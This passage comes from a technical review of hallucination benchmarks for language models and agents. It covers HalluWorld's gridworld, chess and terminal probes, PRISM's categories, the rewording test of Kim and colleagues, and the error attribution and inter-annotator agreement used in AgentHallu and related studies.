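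HalluLens has a similar gap because its definitions overlap. Intrinsic hallucination includes content that the input does not support, while extrinsic hallucination covers content that the input neither supports nor refutes. If a model summarises an article and adds an invented date, the date can fit both definitions. HalluWorld puts overlapping questions in the compound category. This keeps the other categories cleaner, but a high compound rate is little help in deciding what to fix.

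### Categories and remedies

Scoring two kinds of error separately is useful mainly when a developer would fix them differently. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure, but that this does not add to its knowledge. To correct factual errors, the developer has to supply information, for example by letting the model search documents.

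Results on short Wikipedia questions show that a model can have a lower hallucination rate than another and also give fewer correct answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B declined 56.8% of the questions, and 26.8% of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o declined only 4.1%, and 45.2% of its answers were wrong. As a share of all questions, Llama answered 11.6% incorrectly and 31.6% correctly, while GPT-4o answered 43.3% incorrectly and 52.6% correctly (calculated from the published rates). Because the models are different, the comparison does not measure what would happen if GPT-4o declined more often.

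Wu and colleagues tested remedies more directly on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one version on worked solutions to mathematics problems and measured its error rate in each of PRISM's categories, using the mathematics questions to test reasoning.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 43.2% | 67.0% |
| Knowledge missing | 12.0% | 29.6% |
| Instruction-following error | 35.3% | 61.9% |
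| Reasoning error (mathematics) | 95.0% | 89.1% |

The training helped a little in the category it targeted and did considerable damage in the other three. A developer who looked only at the mathematics results would have missed the damage. But the experiment doesn't show that each category has its own remedy. It covers one small model and one narrow training set, and the damage may be a general effect of narrow training. A version trained to follow instructions also improved more on knowledge errors (4.5 points) than on instruction-following errors (1.5 points).

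HalluWorld offers even less evidence about remedies. Liu and colleagues write that different failures need different mitigation, but the main intervention they test is extra reasoning before the answer. In the gridworlds, it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate for perception from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its rate for causal reasoning from 20.1% to 25.2%. In the command-line sessions, it improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in every category, so a developer can't infer from the label "causal" alone whether extra reasoning will help.

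The rewording scheme is the most closely tied to remedies, because testing a new wording also tries out an easy remedy. If a different wording produces the right answer, the developer can start with the prompt before trying retrieval or retraining. Published work often omits this test. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and 11% did so without testing whether the errors survived a change of wording or settings.

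The best choice therefore depends on the decision the breakdown has to support. For an agent that reads logs, HalluWorld's categories are a good starting point because they show which kinds of question the agent handles badly. For a chatbot that answers general questions without documents, those categories would hardly apply, and rewording the questions is more informative. An evaluator can also combine the two methods by assigning each question an ability in advance and then rewording the questions the model gets wrong, but the groups quickly become small. For example, dividing GPT-5.5's 7 command-line errors outside the uncertainty category among four abilities and two rewording outcomes would create eight groups, with an average of less than one error in each.

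### Do cognitive labels mislead?

"Perception", "memory" and "reasoning" are words for what people do, and some researchers' labels come from medicine and psychology. Clinicians use *confabulation* for false statements that patients with brain damage make without intending to deceive. *Semantic illusion* comes from experiments in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's.

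Such labels can mislead because they suggest a cause, and therefore a remedy, that may not apply to a language model. A written note would help someone who has forgotten what was under a boulder and can no longer see the scene. But a model that fails HalluWorld's version of this question already has the information in its input, so a developer who reads "memory failure" and pays for a longer context window would be solving the wrong problem. Kim and colleagues say that language models work through "fundamentally different mechanisms" from human cognition, and claim only that the errors follow a similar pattern.

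Researchers also use the same terms differently. HalluWorld uses "memory" for losing track of earlier input, while PRISM uses it for faulty stored knowledge. Liu and colleagues use "confabulation" for confident answers that the evidence does not justify, without testing whether rewording changes the answer. Researchers disagree about the general term too. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" to "hallucination".

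The usual reply is that the labels describe only what a task demands, not how the model works. This is a good defence of HalluWorld's definitions. Liu and colleagues define perception probes as testing "accurate read-out of values directly present in the current observation", which describes the question and would be just as accurate if a simple text-search program were answering.

The defence is weaker when researchers draw conclusions about the model. Liu and colleagues also suggest that different hallucinations come from distinct kinds of failure, but uneven scores across tasks are not enough to establish that. They acknowledge that their probes measure only a model's outputs and leave its internal workings to future research.

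PRISM cannot rely on this defence, because its categories are explicitly about the stage at which the model failed. Wu and colleagues offer some internal evidence from attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of its input. In their example of a knowledge error, attention was spread over general words and missed the decisive evidence, while in their example of missing knowledge, it was concentrated on misleading words. But a few chosen examples can't show that the categories generally correspond to different internal processes.

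An evaluator can keep the short labels and avoid most of the confusion by stating each result in terms of the task. Readers can check a statement such as "GPT-5.4-mini miscounted the captured pieces in 75% of the games", but "GPT-5.4-mini has a poor memory" is a theory about why it miscounted.

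## Writing test questions that isolate one failure

An evaluator can score each category separately by writing questions that should each require one ability, and labeling each question with that ability before any model answers it. Every wrong answer then counts as a failure of the labeled ability. HalluWorld and PRISM both work this way. Because nobody has to read an answer and guess what went wrong, a program can do most of the marking.

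The method depends on how well each question isolates one ability. If a memory question also requires arithmetic, a model that is bad at arithmetic will get a high memory hallucination rate.

### Gridworlds with computed answers

Liu and colleagues built their gridworlds on MiniGrid, a set of simple maps where an agent moves between squares, picks up objects and opens doors. They added rivers that carry objects along, floods that make squares impassable after a set number of steps, fires that a wet object can put out, and pressure plates that open gates. The simulator records every object at every step, so a program can answer a question such as "How many balls are in view?" by counting them in that record, without a human labeller.

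The 33 levels contain 839 probes, or about 25 per level. Six levels test perception, six test memory, nine test causal reasoning, five test uncertainty, and seven are compound. One level from each of the four single-ability categories shows how the designers try to isolate a failure.

The Dense Array level tests perception. The agent faces regular rows of blue balls with rows of red keys behind them, with a few deliberate exceptions such as a red ball and an empty square. The current map contains everything the questions ask about, so the model needs no earlier input and no rule about how the world changes. A model that assumes the pattern continues will miss the exceptions. When the level was shown as a map of letters, GPT-4o got 22.5% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.4-mini 35.0%, while GPT-5.5 with thinking got them all right.

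In the paper's printed example of this level, however, the answers don't match the map. One question asks for the colour of a ball in the second row, one column to the agent's right. The example gives "red" as the correct answer and marks GPT-4o and o3-mini wrong for answering "blue". But on the printed map that ball is blue, and the red one is three columns to the left. The map also shows 25 blue balls, while the example accepts 14 as the correct count. The level has ten randomised versions, so the map and the questions may come from different ones. If the test itself had the same mismatch, it would count correct answers as hallucinations, so an evaluator should solve a sample of questions by hand, even if a program supplies the answers.

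River Field is a memory level. A notice board shows where several objects were at the start, and a river then carries them east at a fixed speed. The questions come after three, six or nine steps. A ball that starts in column 2 and moves one column per step is in column 8 after six steps, but the board still shows column 2. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to give the position on the board instead of working out the current one. Besides using information about the past, the model has to know what a river does and calculate the result, which is close to what a causal question requires. A longer delay didn't always make the task harder. Between six and nine steps, the error rate of GPT-5.5 with thinking rose from 10.0% to 22.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 20.8% to zero.

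In Flood Room, a causal level, water covers one more row of the map at each step, and the agent must reach a raised goal before the water cuts off its path. The questions are about what will be passable later. For example, if row 4 floods at step 4 and the agent can't reach it before step 5, the route is blocked, even though it looks open on the current map. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on this level, but o3 got 43.3% wrong and o4-mini got 33.3% wrong.

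In Fog of War, the uncertainty level with the four sealed rooms and the notice board, the designers withhold evidence, but the correct answer also depends on the conflict rule. If the model may rely on the board, it can reasonably repeat what the board shows about a room, but if only its own observations count, it should reply that it can't determine the answer. The instructions have to state which rule applies, or the question will test how much a model relies on notices as well as whether it recognises missing evidence.

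Levels are plain text files, so a researcher can create a variant by changing one setting, such as when a flood reaches a fire. Liu and colleagues provide an editor for this and report building one new level in under eight minutes. They also provide a recorder that lets a researcher walk through a level, stop at any step and add a question.

With the recorder, the researcher checks the simulator's display and types in the correct answer instead of having it computed, which makes mistakes more likely. In the example level, the flood puts out a fire at step 4 according to the paper's list of levels, but at step 14 in the recorder example. Two of the example's questions, at steps 8 and 12, are written as if the fire is still burning, which is correct only if it goes out at step 14. The steps may be counted from different starting points, but anyone who adds questions by hand would need to check.

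### Chess positions that a model is unlikely to know

Chess games are common in training data, so a model might answer by recalling familiar positions instead of reading the board. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues start from puzzle positions on Lichess, a free chess site, and play 14 random legal moves before asking any questions. The resulting position is unlikely to appear in any published game. A chess engine then computes the answers.

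The designers also chose cases where a quick look at the board isn't enough. One question asks whether a player can legally capture a certain piece. When the answer is no, it is often because the capturing piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king to attack. Another question asks whether a piece under attack is defended.

These choices make the questions harder, but they also mix skills from different categories. To identify a pin, a model has to see where the pieces are, know the rules and work out what would happen to the king after the capture. That last step is a small causal problem, although the benchmark classifies the question as perception because the board is visible.

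The form of the answer also affects the rates. All three perception questions are yes-or-no questions, so a model that guesses will get about half of them wrong if both answers are equally common. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini without thinking have perception rates between 49.3% and 51.3%. On the memory question, which asks for the number of captured pieces, their rates are between 83.3% and 91.7%. These models may be guessing in both cases, and a guess is much more likely to be right when there are only two possible answers, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at reading a board than at following a game. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the same form of answer in every category, or can at least publish the error rate that guessing would produce.

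### Questions from recorded terminal sessions

The command-line part is the most realistic of the three. Liu and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini attempted 110 software tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, in a total of 132 runs.
2. A program recorded each command, its output and the state of the relevant files.
3. GPT-5.4 read these records and wrote questions with answers, using evidence such as file listings and modification times.
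4. GPT-5.4 also scored each question from 1 to 5 for answerability and difficulty. Liu and colleagues kept those with a 5 for answerability and at least a 4 for difficulty, which left 529.
5. The tested models read the session, usually 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, and answered in a fixed form such as "outcome=ok", which a simple rule can mark.

GPT-4o-mini never received the questions, so they could not have influenced its behaviour. But the answer key is less certain than in the gridworlds, because GPT-5.4 wrote it and then judged its own work. The marking rule makes scoring consistent, but it can't correct a wrong answer in the key.

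Errors in the answer key would matter most for the best models. If 2% of the key's answers were wrong, about 11 questions would be affected. If GPT-5.5 with thinking had answered all of those correctly, they would account for about a third of its 31 recorded errors. An evaluator who uses a model to write questions can estimate the key's error rate by having people answer a random sample without seeing the key, then investigating every disagreement.

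An answer key written by one model might also favour models from the same developer, because they could make the same mistakes. The results don't settle this. GPT-5.5 comes first, but GPT-5.4-mini gets 50.3% of the questions wrong, nearly twice as many as GLM-5, an open-weight model from another developer.

The difficulty filter also makes the remaining perception questions likely to require more than perception. The difficulty score measures how much reasoning a question requires, so a question that only asks for a value on the screen should get a low score and be dropped. In one printed example, a table lists ten commands and gives, for each one, the time at which a folder was last modified and a hash, a short code that changes when the folder's listing changes. The question asks which commands changed the hash but not the time (250 and 256). All the information is in view, but the model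 has to compare each row with the one before it in two columns, which is a small reasoning task.

Shortening long sessions can also change what a question tests. When a session exceeds 60,000 characters, Liu and colleagues cut out the middle. If the evidence for a memory question was in that part, the model can no longer answer from the record, however good its memory is.

### PRISM's choice of sources

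HalluWorld controls the world that its questions are about. PRISM, a benchmark of 9,448 questions in 65 tasks, also covers real-world knowledge, so Wu and colleagues instead chose sources that should rule out other explanations for a wrong answer.

| Category | Questions | Typical material | How it should exclude other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing | 2,078 | Recent news, invented things, private information, specialist questions | The model could not have learned the answer |
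| Knowledge error | 1,933 | Misconceptions, public facts, different things with the same name | The facts are public, so the model has probably encountered them |
| Reasoning error | 2,995 | Mathematics, code, logic, summaries | The prompt contains the necessary facts |
| Instruction-following error | 2,442 | Required formats, lengths and languages | The prompt states the rule |

The recent news dates from March to November 2025, after the training data ended for most of the tested models. The correct reply to most questions about this news, and to the questions about private or invented things, is a fixed phrase meaning "no information".

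Wu and colleagues started with 33,334 candidate questions, which cleaning reduced to 28,042. Language models then put each question into a standard form, looked for evidence to support the answer, assigned a category and scored the question's quality, including how clearly it targeted a single category. This left 14,582 questions. Two panels of 40 experts then reviewed these, one panel for the two knowledge categories and the other for reasoning and instructions, and judged whether each question's main difficulty came from its assigned category. About 65% of the questions passed.

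This is a more thorough check than HalluWorld's command-line questions received, but it still relied on one of the models being tested. Gemini 3 Pro searched for the supporting evidence, and questions without evidence were dropped. It later ranked second of the 24 models evaluated. Its rank does not prove that it had an advantage, but a cautious evaluator would use a model outside the comparison for the search.

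Each question's category is a prediction, because the classifier was told to choose the mistake a model would be most likely to make, based only on the question. One example, which asks why hurricanes rotate anticlockwise in the Northern Hemisphere, is labelled "knowledge error". But if a model had never encountered the correct explanation, the Coriolis effect, its mistake would belong under missing knowledge. The same question can therefore belong in different categories for different models. Wu and colleagues also say they looked for rare facts that are not in a model's memory when they collected material for the knowledge-error category, but by their own definitions, a fact the model never learned belongs under missing knowledge.

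One of Wu and colleagues' own cases has the same problem. A passage states that Albert Einstein was born in Paris, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, answers Paris. They present this as a case of missing knowledge, but the model had the knowledge. Its written reasoning includes the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, then follows the passage instead.

#### Results for 24 models

Wu and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 12 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The medians in the table below were calculated from the published rates.

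| Category | Lowest rate | Median | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing | 5.6% (GPT-5.2) | 8.8% | 18.4% (Llama-3-8B) |
| Knowledge error | 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18.9% | 26.2% (GLM-4) |
| Reasoning error | 17.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 28.8% | 54.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Instruction-following error | 10.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 15.9% | 32.5% (Llama-3-8B) |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average over the four categories, at 13.9%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3%. No model was best in every category.

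Wu and colleagues calculate these hallucination rates by converting each task's score to a percentage and subtracting it from 100, so the rates can include faults other than false answers. For open-ended tasks, a language model acting as judge assigns the score. In the programming task, the judge gives equal weight to correctness, completeness, efficiency and readability, so a correct program that runs slowly or is hard to read still adds to the hallucination rate. For GPT-5.2, programming and mathematics account for just over half of the reasoning rate (calculated from its scores on the ten reasoning tasks). The high reasoning rates may therefore reflect hard problems and strict marking as much as false claims.

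The results for missing knowledge also vary with how well the questions exclude other causes. GPT-5.2 made 11 errors on the 1,221 questions about recent, private or invented things (0.9%) and 161 errors on the 857 specialist questions (18.8%; both rates calculated from the task results). The specialist questions come from existing question sets in fields such as medicine and science, so a model may well have learned the answers. This means 94% of the errors in this category come from the questions that give the weakest evidence of missing knowledge. GPT-5.2 got 8.3% of all 2,078 questions wrong, but the published rate is 5.6% because Wu and colleagues give the 22 tasks equal weight in the average.

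Finally, a question can fail to isolate one ability because its demands conflict. A worked example in one of PRISM's instruction-following prompts requires the product of 8 and 9 to be written in capital letters, without digits or the letter E. The correct product, seventy-two, contains an E. The example gives the answer "SIXTY-TWO", which follows every formatting rule but is false, so it counts as a hallucination under the reference-world definition.

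### Building variants from one fact

An evaluator can rule out many alternative explanations for a failure by starting with one fact and changing as little as possible between categories. In this invented example, a greenhouse produces three daily reports of 12 lines each, and the fact is that vent B is open. Every version of the question begins with the same rules: turning switch 2 on opens vent B, turning it off closes the vent, nothing else moves the vent, and any change since the last report would appear in the next one. The model can always answer "yes", "no" or "can't be determined".

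| Version | Change to the reports | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The latest report includes "Vent B: open" among 11 temperature readings | Is vent B open? | Yes |
| Perception | Lines about 11 other vents, mostly closed, replace the temperature readings | Is vent B open? | Yes |
| Memory | The line about vent B moves to the first report and swaps places with a temperature reading | Is vent B open? | Yes |
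| Causal | None | If someone turned switch 2 off now, would vent B be open? | No |
| Uncertainty | A temperature reading replaces the line about vent B, and no other report mentions the vent | Is vent B open? | Can't be determined |

The vent is open in the reference world in all five versions. The perception, memory and uncertainty versions change what the model can read, which Liu and colleagues call the view, while the causal version changes only the question. All the reports have the same number of lines, so a longer input can't explain a higher error rate.

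Small details can still spoil the design. If a report gives the position of switch 2, the model can work out whether the vent is open, and "can't be determined" becomes the wrong answer in the uncertainty version. Without the rule that changes appear in the next report, the same answer would be defensible in the memory version, because someone might have closed the vent since the first day. The evaluator also needs a mirrored set in which the vent starts closed and the causal question is about turning the switch on. Otherwise, a model that always answers "yes" would get perfect scores on perception and memory but fail every causal question.

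The causal version needs an extra control question because the model has to read the rule about the switch as well as the fact about the vent. The evaluator can ask which switch controls vent B. If the model answers both control questions correctly but gets the causal question wrong, it has probably read the information but failed to apply it.

The evaluator can produce a hundred such sets from a template by changing the objects, names and positions. The controls make the scores easier to interpret. Suppose a model gets the control wrong in 4 of 100 sets and the memory version wrong in 20, including 3 where it also failed the control. Its memory error rate is 20%. But in the 96 sets where it answered correctly with the fact in the latest report, it failed 17 times (17.7%) when the fact was in an earlier one. The other three errors may have nothing to do with memory.

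HalluWorld includes several pairs of levels that differ in one respect. In Persistent Chain, the agent triggers a series of mechanisms with permanent effects. One version has a notice board that correctly explains this rule, and the other has none. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of the questions wrong without the board and 42.0% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's causal reasoning even when they are accurate.

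The other models' results weaken this as a general claim. Of the 15 models tested, eight had lower error rates with the board, five had higher rates and two were unchanged. GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell from 28.7% to 8.8%. The pair isolates the effect of the board well, but that effect varies by model.

### Questions that need several abilities

Some tasks can't be reduced to one ability. For example, HalluWorld labels the legal-move question in chess as memory in one table and compound in others, and both labels are understandable.

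Testing variants of the question is more useful here than arguing about the label. If the evaluator supplies the final position, the model no longer has to reconstruct it from the moves, and most of the remaining errors should come from applying the rules. Liu and colleagues came close to this experiment with their misleading FEN, a code that had two pieces swapped but still gave the correct location of nearly every piece.

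Seven models got more than 80% of the legal-move questions wrong without the code. With it, four of them got only 38% to 46% wrong. GLM-5's error rate fell from 94% to 38%, and GPT-4o's from 90% to 46%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved less, from 84% to 64%, while Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4o-mini still got at least 96% wrong. This suggests that reconstructing the position was a large part of the problem for GLM-5 and GPT-4o. Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4o-mini apparently had other difficulties, such as applying the rules or using the code. A version with a correct code would make the comparison cleaner.

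### Artificial settings

Simple settings make it easier to exclude other causes of failure, but the results may not carry over to real use. GPT-5.5 with thinking has a causal failure rate of 25.3% in the gridworlds, 1.0% in chess without the FEN and 0.9% in the recorded command-line sessions. Anyone relying only on the gridworld figure would greatly overestimate how often this model misjudged cause and effect in those sessions.

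A model's error rate can also depend on whether it is acting in the setting when it answers. In a separate gridworld experiment, Liu and colleagues compared models that answered questions while navigating a level with models that saw the same states without navigating. GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4% while navigating and 40.7% when not navigating. Five of the 12 models made significantly fewer errors while navigating, and none made significantly more. A written test can therefore overstate how often an agent will fail during a task.

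Organisations can reduce this problem by building variants from their own material. A company that uses an agent to read server logs could take a real log, choose one recorded fact and make the same changes as in the greenhouse example. The log would keep its usual length and clutter, and the correct answer to every version would still be known. The company would have to check more carefully for other lines that reveal the fact, because real logs often record the same event in several places.

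## Sorting errors after the model has answered

An evaluator can also let a model do ordinary tasks, collect its errors, and then assign each one to a category. This method needs no purpose-built questions, so it suits general-knowledge questions, web searches and other real work. But the evaluator has to infer the cause of each error from the wrong answer, and two people may infer different causes.

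Sorting errors this way also gives each category's share of the errors rather than its error rate. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 values from documents and misreads 20, then draws 50 conclusions from them and gets 10 wrong. Two-thirds of its errors are perception errors, although it misreads only 1% of the values and gets 20% of the conclusions wrong. To calculate a rate for each category, the evaluator would have to count how many times the model could have made each kind of error, and few studies of ordinary tasks do this.

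### The rewording test

An evaluator applies the rewording scheme of Kim and colleagues in three steps:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is correct, there is no error to label.
2. Ask about ten rewordings that mean the same thing and contain no hints.
3. Label the error a *semantic illusion* if any answer is correct, *expressed uncertainty* if none is but the model expresses doubt in at least one, and a *confabulation* otherwise.

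For example, a model gives the wrong name when a user asks who designed the Sydney Opera House. A fair rewording is "Who was the architect of the Sydney Opera House?", but "Which Danish architect designed the Sydney Opera House?" is unfair because it narrows down the answer.

The table shows invented results for four questions that a model first answered confidently and wrongly.

| Question | Rewordings 1–5 | Rewordings 6–10 | Label after 5 | Label after 10 |
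|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 wrong | 4 wrong, 1 correct | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| B | 5 wrong | 5 wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| C | 5 wrong | 4 wrong, 1 "I'm not sure" | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
| D | 4 wrong, 1 "I'm not sure" | 4 wrong, 1 correct | Expressed uncertainty | Semantic illusion |

Three of the four errors count as confabulations after five rewordings, but only one does after ten. Extra rewordings can never raise the number, and may lower it, because a single correct or doubtful answer rules out the label. Two studies can therefore report different confabulation rates for the same model because one used more rewordings.

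The label describes the whole set of answers, so it may not fit the answer the user saw. In question C, the user received a confident false answer, but Kim and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt when answering one of the rewordings.

A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. If a model guesses at random between "yes" and "no", it has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. With four equally plausible answers, the chance is still 94%. The test therefore works best on questions with many possible answers, such as those asking for names or dates. It would be of very little use for the yes-or-no perception questions in HalluWorld's chess test.

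### Results for two small models

Kim and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had to answer from stored knowledge. The full test combined 30 rewordings of each question with three or four instructions and five settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. With three instructions, this produces 450 answers per question.

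Using ten rewordings instead of all 30 gave similar labels, with a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels were also fairly stable when the randomness settings changed. Llama gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time.

Testing ten rewordings of a question still misses some semantic illusions. In the median case, Llama answered only 13% of the 30 rewordings correctly, or about four, and Gemma 17%. If four of the 30 are answered correctly, a random ten would include none of them 18% of the time (calculated from the published median). An error classed as a semantic illusion also isn't necessarily easy to fix. At these rates, a user who rewords the question once will usually get another wrong answer, and can't know which wording to trust.

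Kim and colleagues also checked whether the rewordings gave away the answers. On average, rewording a question barely changed the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This was true of both semantic illusions and confabulations, so hints in the rewordings are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

The instructions strongly affected the labels. Three asked only for a short answer, while the fourth also told the model it could say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the shares of errors with ten rewordings.

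| Instructions used | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The 32-point fall in the confabulation share shows that the models would usually admit to doubt about these questions if someone invited them to. They didn't necessarily give fewer confident wrong answers to the original questions, because a single expression of doubt, possibly only after the fourth instruction, is enough to stop a question from counting as confabulation. Anyone who publishes a confabulation rate therefore has to specify the instructions as well as the number of rewordings.

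#### Which errors existing methods correct

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to compare 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these rely on signs of uncertainty, such as hedged wording, inconsistent answers or patterns in the model's internal activity. With the three answer-only instructions, these seven corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. With the fourth instruction added, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%.

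These percentages leave out the errors the methods failed to flag, which were about a third of each type with the answer-only instructions. When those errors are included, the methods corrected roughly 19% of semantic illusions and 3% of confabulations (calculated from the averages). A single correction rate for both types would depend mainly on how many semantic illusions the test contained.

The evidence on detection is weaker. With the answer-only instructions, the seven methods missed nearly the same share of confabulations (34.2%) and semantic illusions (35.6%). With the fourth instruction, they missed 50.4% of confabulations, but that figure comes from the 4% of errors still labeled confabulations, and the methods varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points.

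The methods were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, which readers can already see. A detector can therefore score well on a mixed set of errors by flagging many answers like "I don't know" while missing a large share of the confident errors that readers can't spot for themselves.

### Is the test circular?

A confabulation is by definition an error that persists under every rewording of the prompt. If methods that vary the prompt failed to correct such errors, the result would be unsurprising and might only restate the definition.

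Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to assign the labels. The correction methods received the original question but not the rewordings or the labels. The gap also appeared in methods that don't use rewording.

This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the same prompts produce both the label and the correction, but the two are still related. For the median semantic illusion, the model answers 13% or 17% of the rewordings correctly, so a method that only prompted it again might correct a similar share by chance. That method would correct almost no confabulations, because the labelling has already removed every question that the model got right on another attempt. The labelling also varied the randomness settings, so even methods that change how the model chooses its words aren't fully independent of it.

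Methods that supply outside information provide better evidence, because the definition allows a document to correct a confabulation. If confabulations come from missing knowledge, documents should be especially useful for correcting them. These methods corrected about 20% of confabulations, more than the other methods did, but they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. The labels therefore predict a difference in correction rates that the definition doesn't guarantee.

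However, they may only be predicting difficulty. Facts that a model never gets right could be obscure ones that are also harder to find in documents. If so, semantic illusions and confabulations are the easier and harder ends of one scale. The test would still help a developer choose a remedy, but it wouldn't show that the two kinds of error have different causes.

### Labelling the errors of agents

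The rewording test is hard to apply to an agent that has searched the web, run a program and written a report. Rerunning the whole task ten times is expensive, and each run may go wrong in a different place. Researchers therefore usually have people or a language model read the record of the run and label the errors they find.

For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind HalluWorld, collected 693 agent runs averaging 7.6 steps. In 443 of these, the agent finished the task with a plausible but wrong result, which they count as a hallucination. Ten graduate-level annotators labelled each of these runs with the step responsible, an explanation and one of five categories.

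| Category | Runs | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | Basing the plan on a fact that doesn't exist |
| Retrieval | 82 | Misrepresenting a source in a summary |
| Reasoning | 118 | Making a mistake in a calculation |
| Human interaction | 73 | Passing on incorrect information from the user |
| Tool use | 103 | Calling a tool with the wrong settings |

Some of these errors, such as calling an unnecessary tool, may involve no false claim, so they would not be hallucinations under the reference-world definition. Liu, Yang and colleagues also deliberately balanced the categories, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each one is in practice.

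### First error, main error or every error

A run can contain several errors, so the labellers need a rule for which ones count. In an invented example, an agent has to add up three invoices without tax. At step 2 it misreads one amount, then rereads the page and corrects itself at step 3. At step 5 it forgets the instruction to leave out tax, and the total is wrong. Labellers who count only the first mistake would record a perception failure. Those who count only the first mistake responsible for the wrong total would record a memory failure, and those who count every mistake would record both.

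*AgentHallu* uses a first-error rule based on what would have happened otherwise. A step counts as responsible if correcting it, and letting the agent continue from there, would turn the wrong result into a correct one. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

responsible step = min { t : the result is wrong, and correcting step t would make it right }

In the invoice example, correcting step 5 would fix the total, but correcting step 2 would not affect it because the agent had already recovered from that mistake. In practice, the annotators judged which step mattered by reading the record and tracing the error back to its origin.

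*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) also asked experts to name a single decisive step and the agent responsible for it. But experts can disagree about which step was decisive. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one run from that paper and found that the agents had recovered from the marked error by switching from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path.

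Barke and colleagues first mark every failure in a run and then choose the earliest one from which the agent doesn't recover. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents work together, they found 295 failures, and 68% of the runs contained at least two. Labeling one failure per run therefore covers only 44 of the 295, or 15%.

Some studies keep every label instead. *OSReward* (2026) allows several error types for each failed run of an agent that operates a computer screen. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, recorded both kinds of label for 536 failed agent runs. Their categories cover all failures, not only hallucinations, but they show how the choice of rule can change a profile.

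| Category | Runs with this as the main label | Runs with this as one of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a constraint | 125 (23%) | 439 (82%) |
| Repeated steps or stopped making progress | 69 (13%) | 288 (54%) |
| Left a technical problem unresolved | 203 (38%) | 289 (54%) |
| Plan, action and outcome didn't match | 139 (26%) | 466 (87%) |

Unresolved technical problems are the most common main label, but they drop to third, almost level with repeated steps, when all labels are counted. The percentages in the last column add up to 277% because the average run has 2.77 labels.

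Giving each failure a single label helps a developer decide what to fix first, and the category shares add up to 100%. But the label tends to go to early errors. If an agent's plans are often wrong, its later reasoning errors rarely receive the label, so they may seem to increase once the developer improves the planning. Multiple labels show more accurately how common each fault is, although some of the later errors may only be consequences of the first.

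### Agreement between labellers

If two people label the same errors and often disagree, the profile depends on who labeled them. The simplest check is the percentage of errors on which they agree. In *AgentHallu*, the annotators' initial agreement was 98.9% on whether a run contained a hallucination, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

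Percentages can be misleading because labellers sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned categories at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two labellers both put 90% of errors under perception and 10% under memory without reading them. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the errors. Since pₒ and pₑ are both 82%, kappa is 0.

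*AgentHallu*'s 81.9% agreement is much better than that because its categories are more evenly balanced. If the annotators used the categories in the proportions of the final dataset, chance agreement would be about 21% and kappa about 0.77 (estimated from the published counts).

Barke and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.89 among three annotators, which they describe as near perfect, but they measured it on only 30 runs. Luan and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, and found 0.62 for the main category. Agreement varied between categories and was lowest, at 0.374, for repeated steps and stalled progress, probably because it's hard to say when persistence turns into repetition. A fourth annotator reviewed all 536 runs and changed the labels in 21% of them, and 86 of the 123 labels added were in this category. The count for this category is therefore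 less trustworthy than the others, and an average kappa wouldn't show this.

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistake. The *AgentHallu* annotators worked from explanations and suggested labels that language models had prepared. They had to check the suggestions, but seeing the same ones may have made them agree more often than they would have independently.

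### Language models as labellers

Reading agent runs is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Many researchers therefore use a *judge model*, a language model that reads the record and assigns the labels. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) used one to sort the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets, a task that would hardly be practical by hand.

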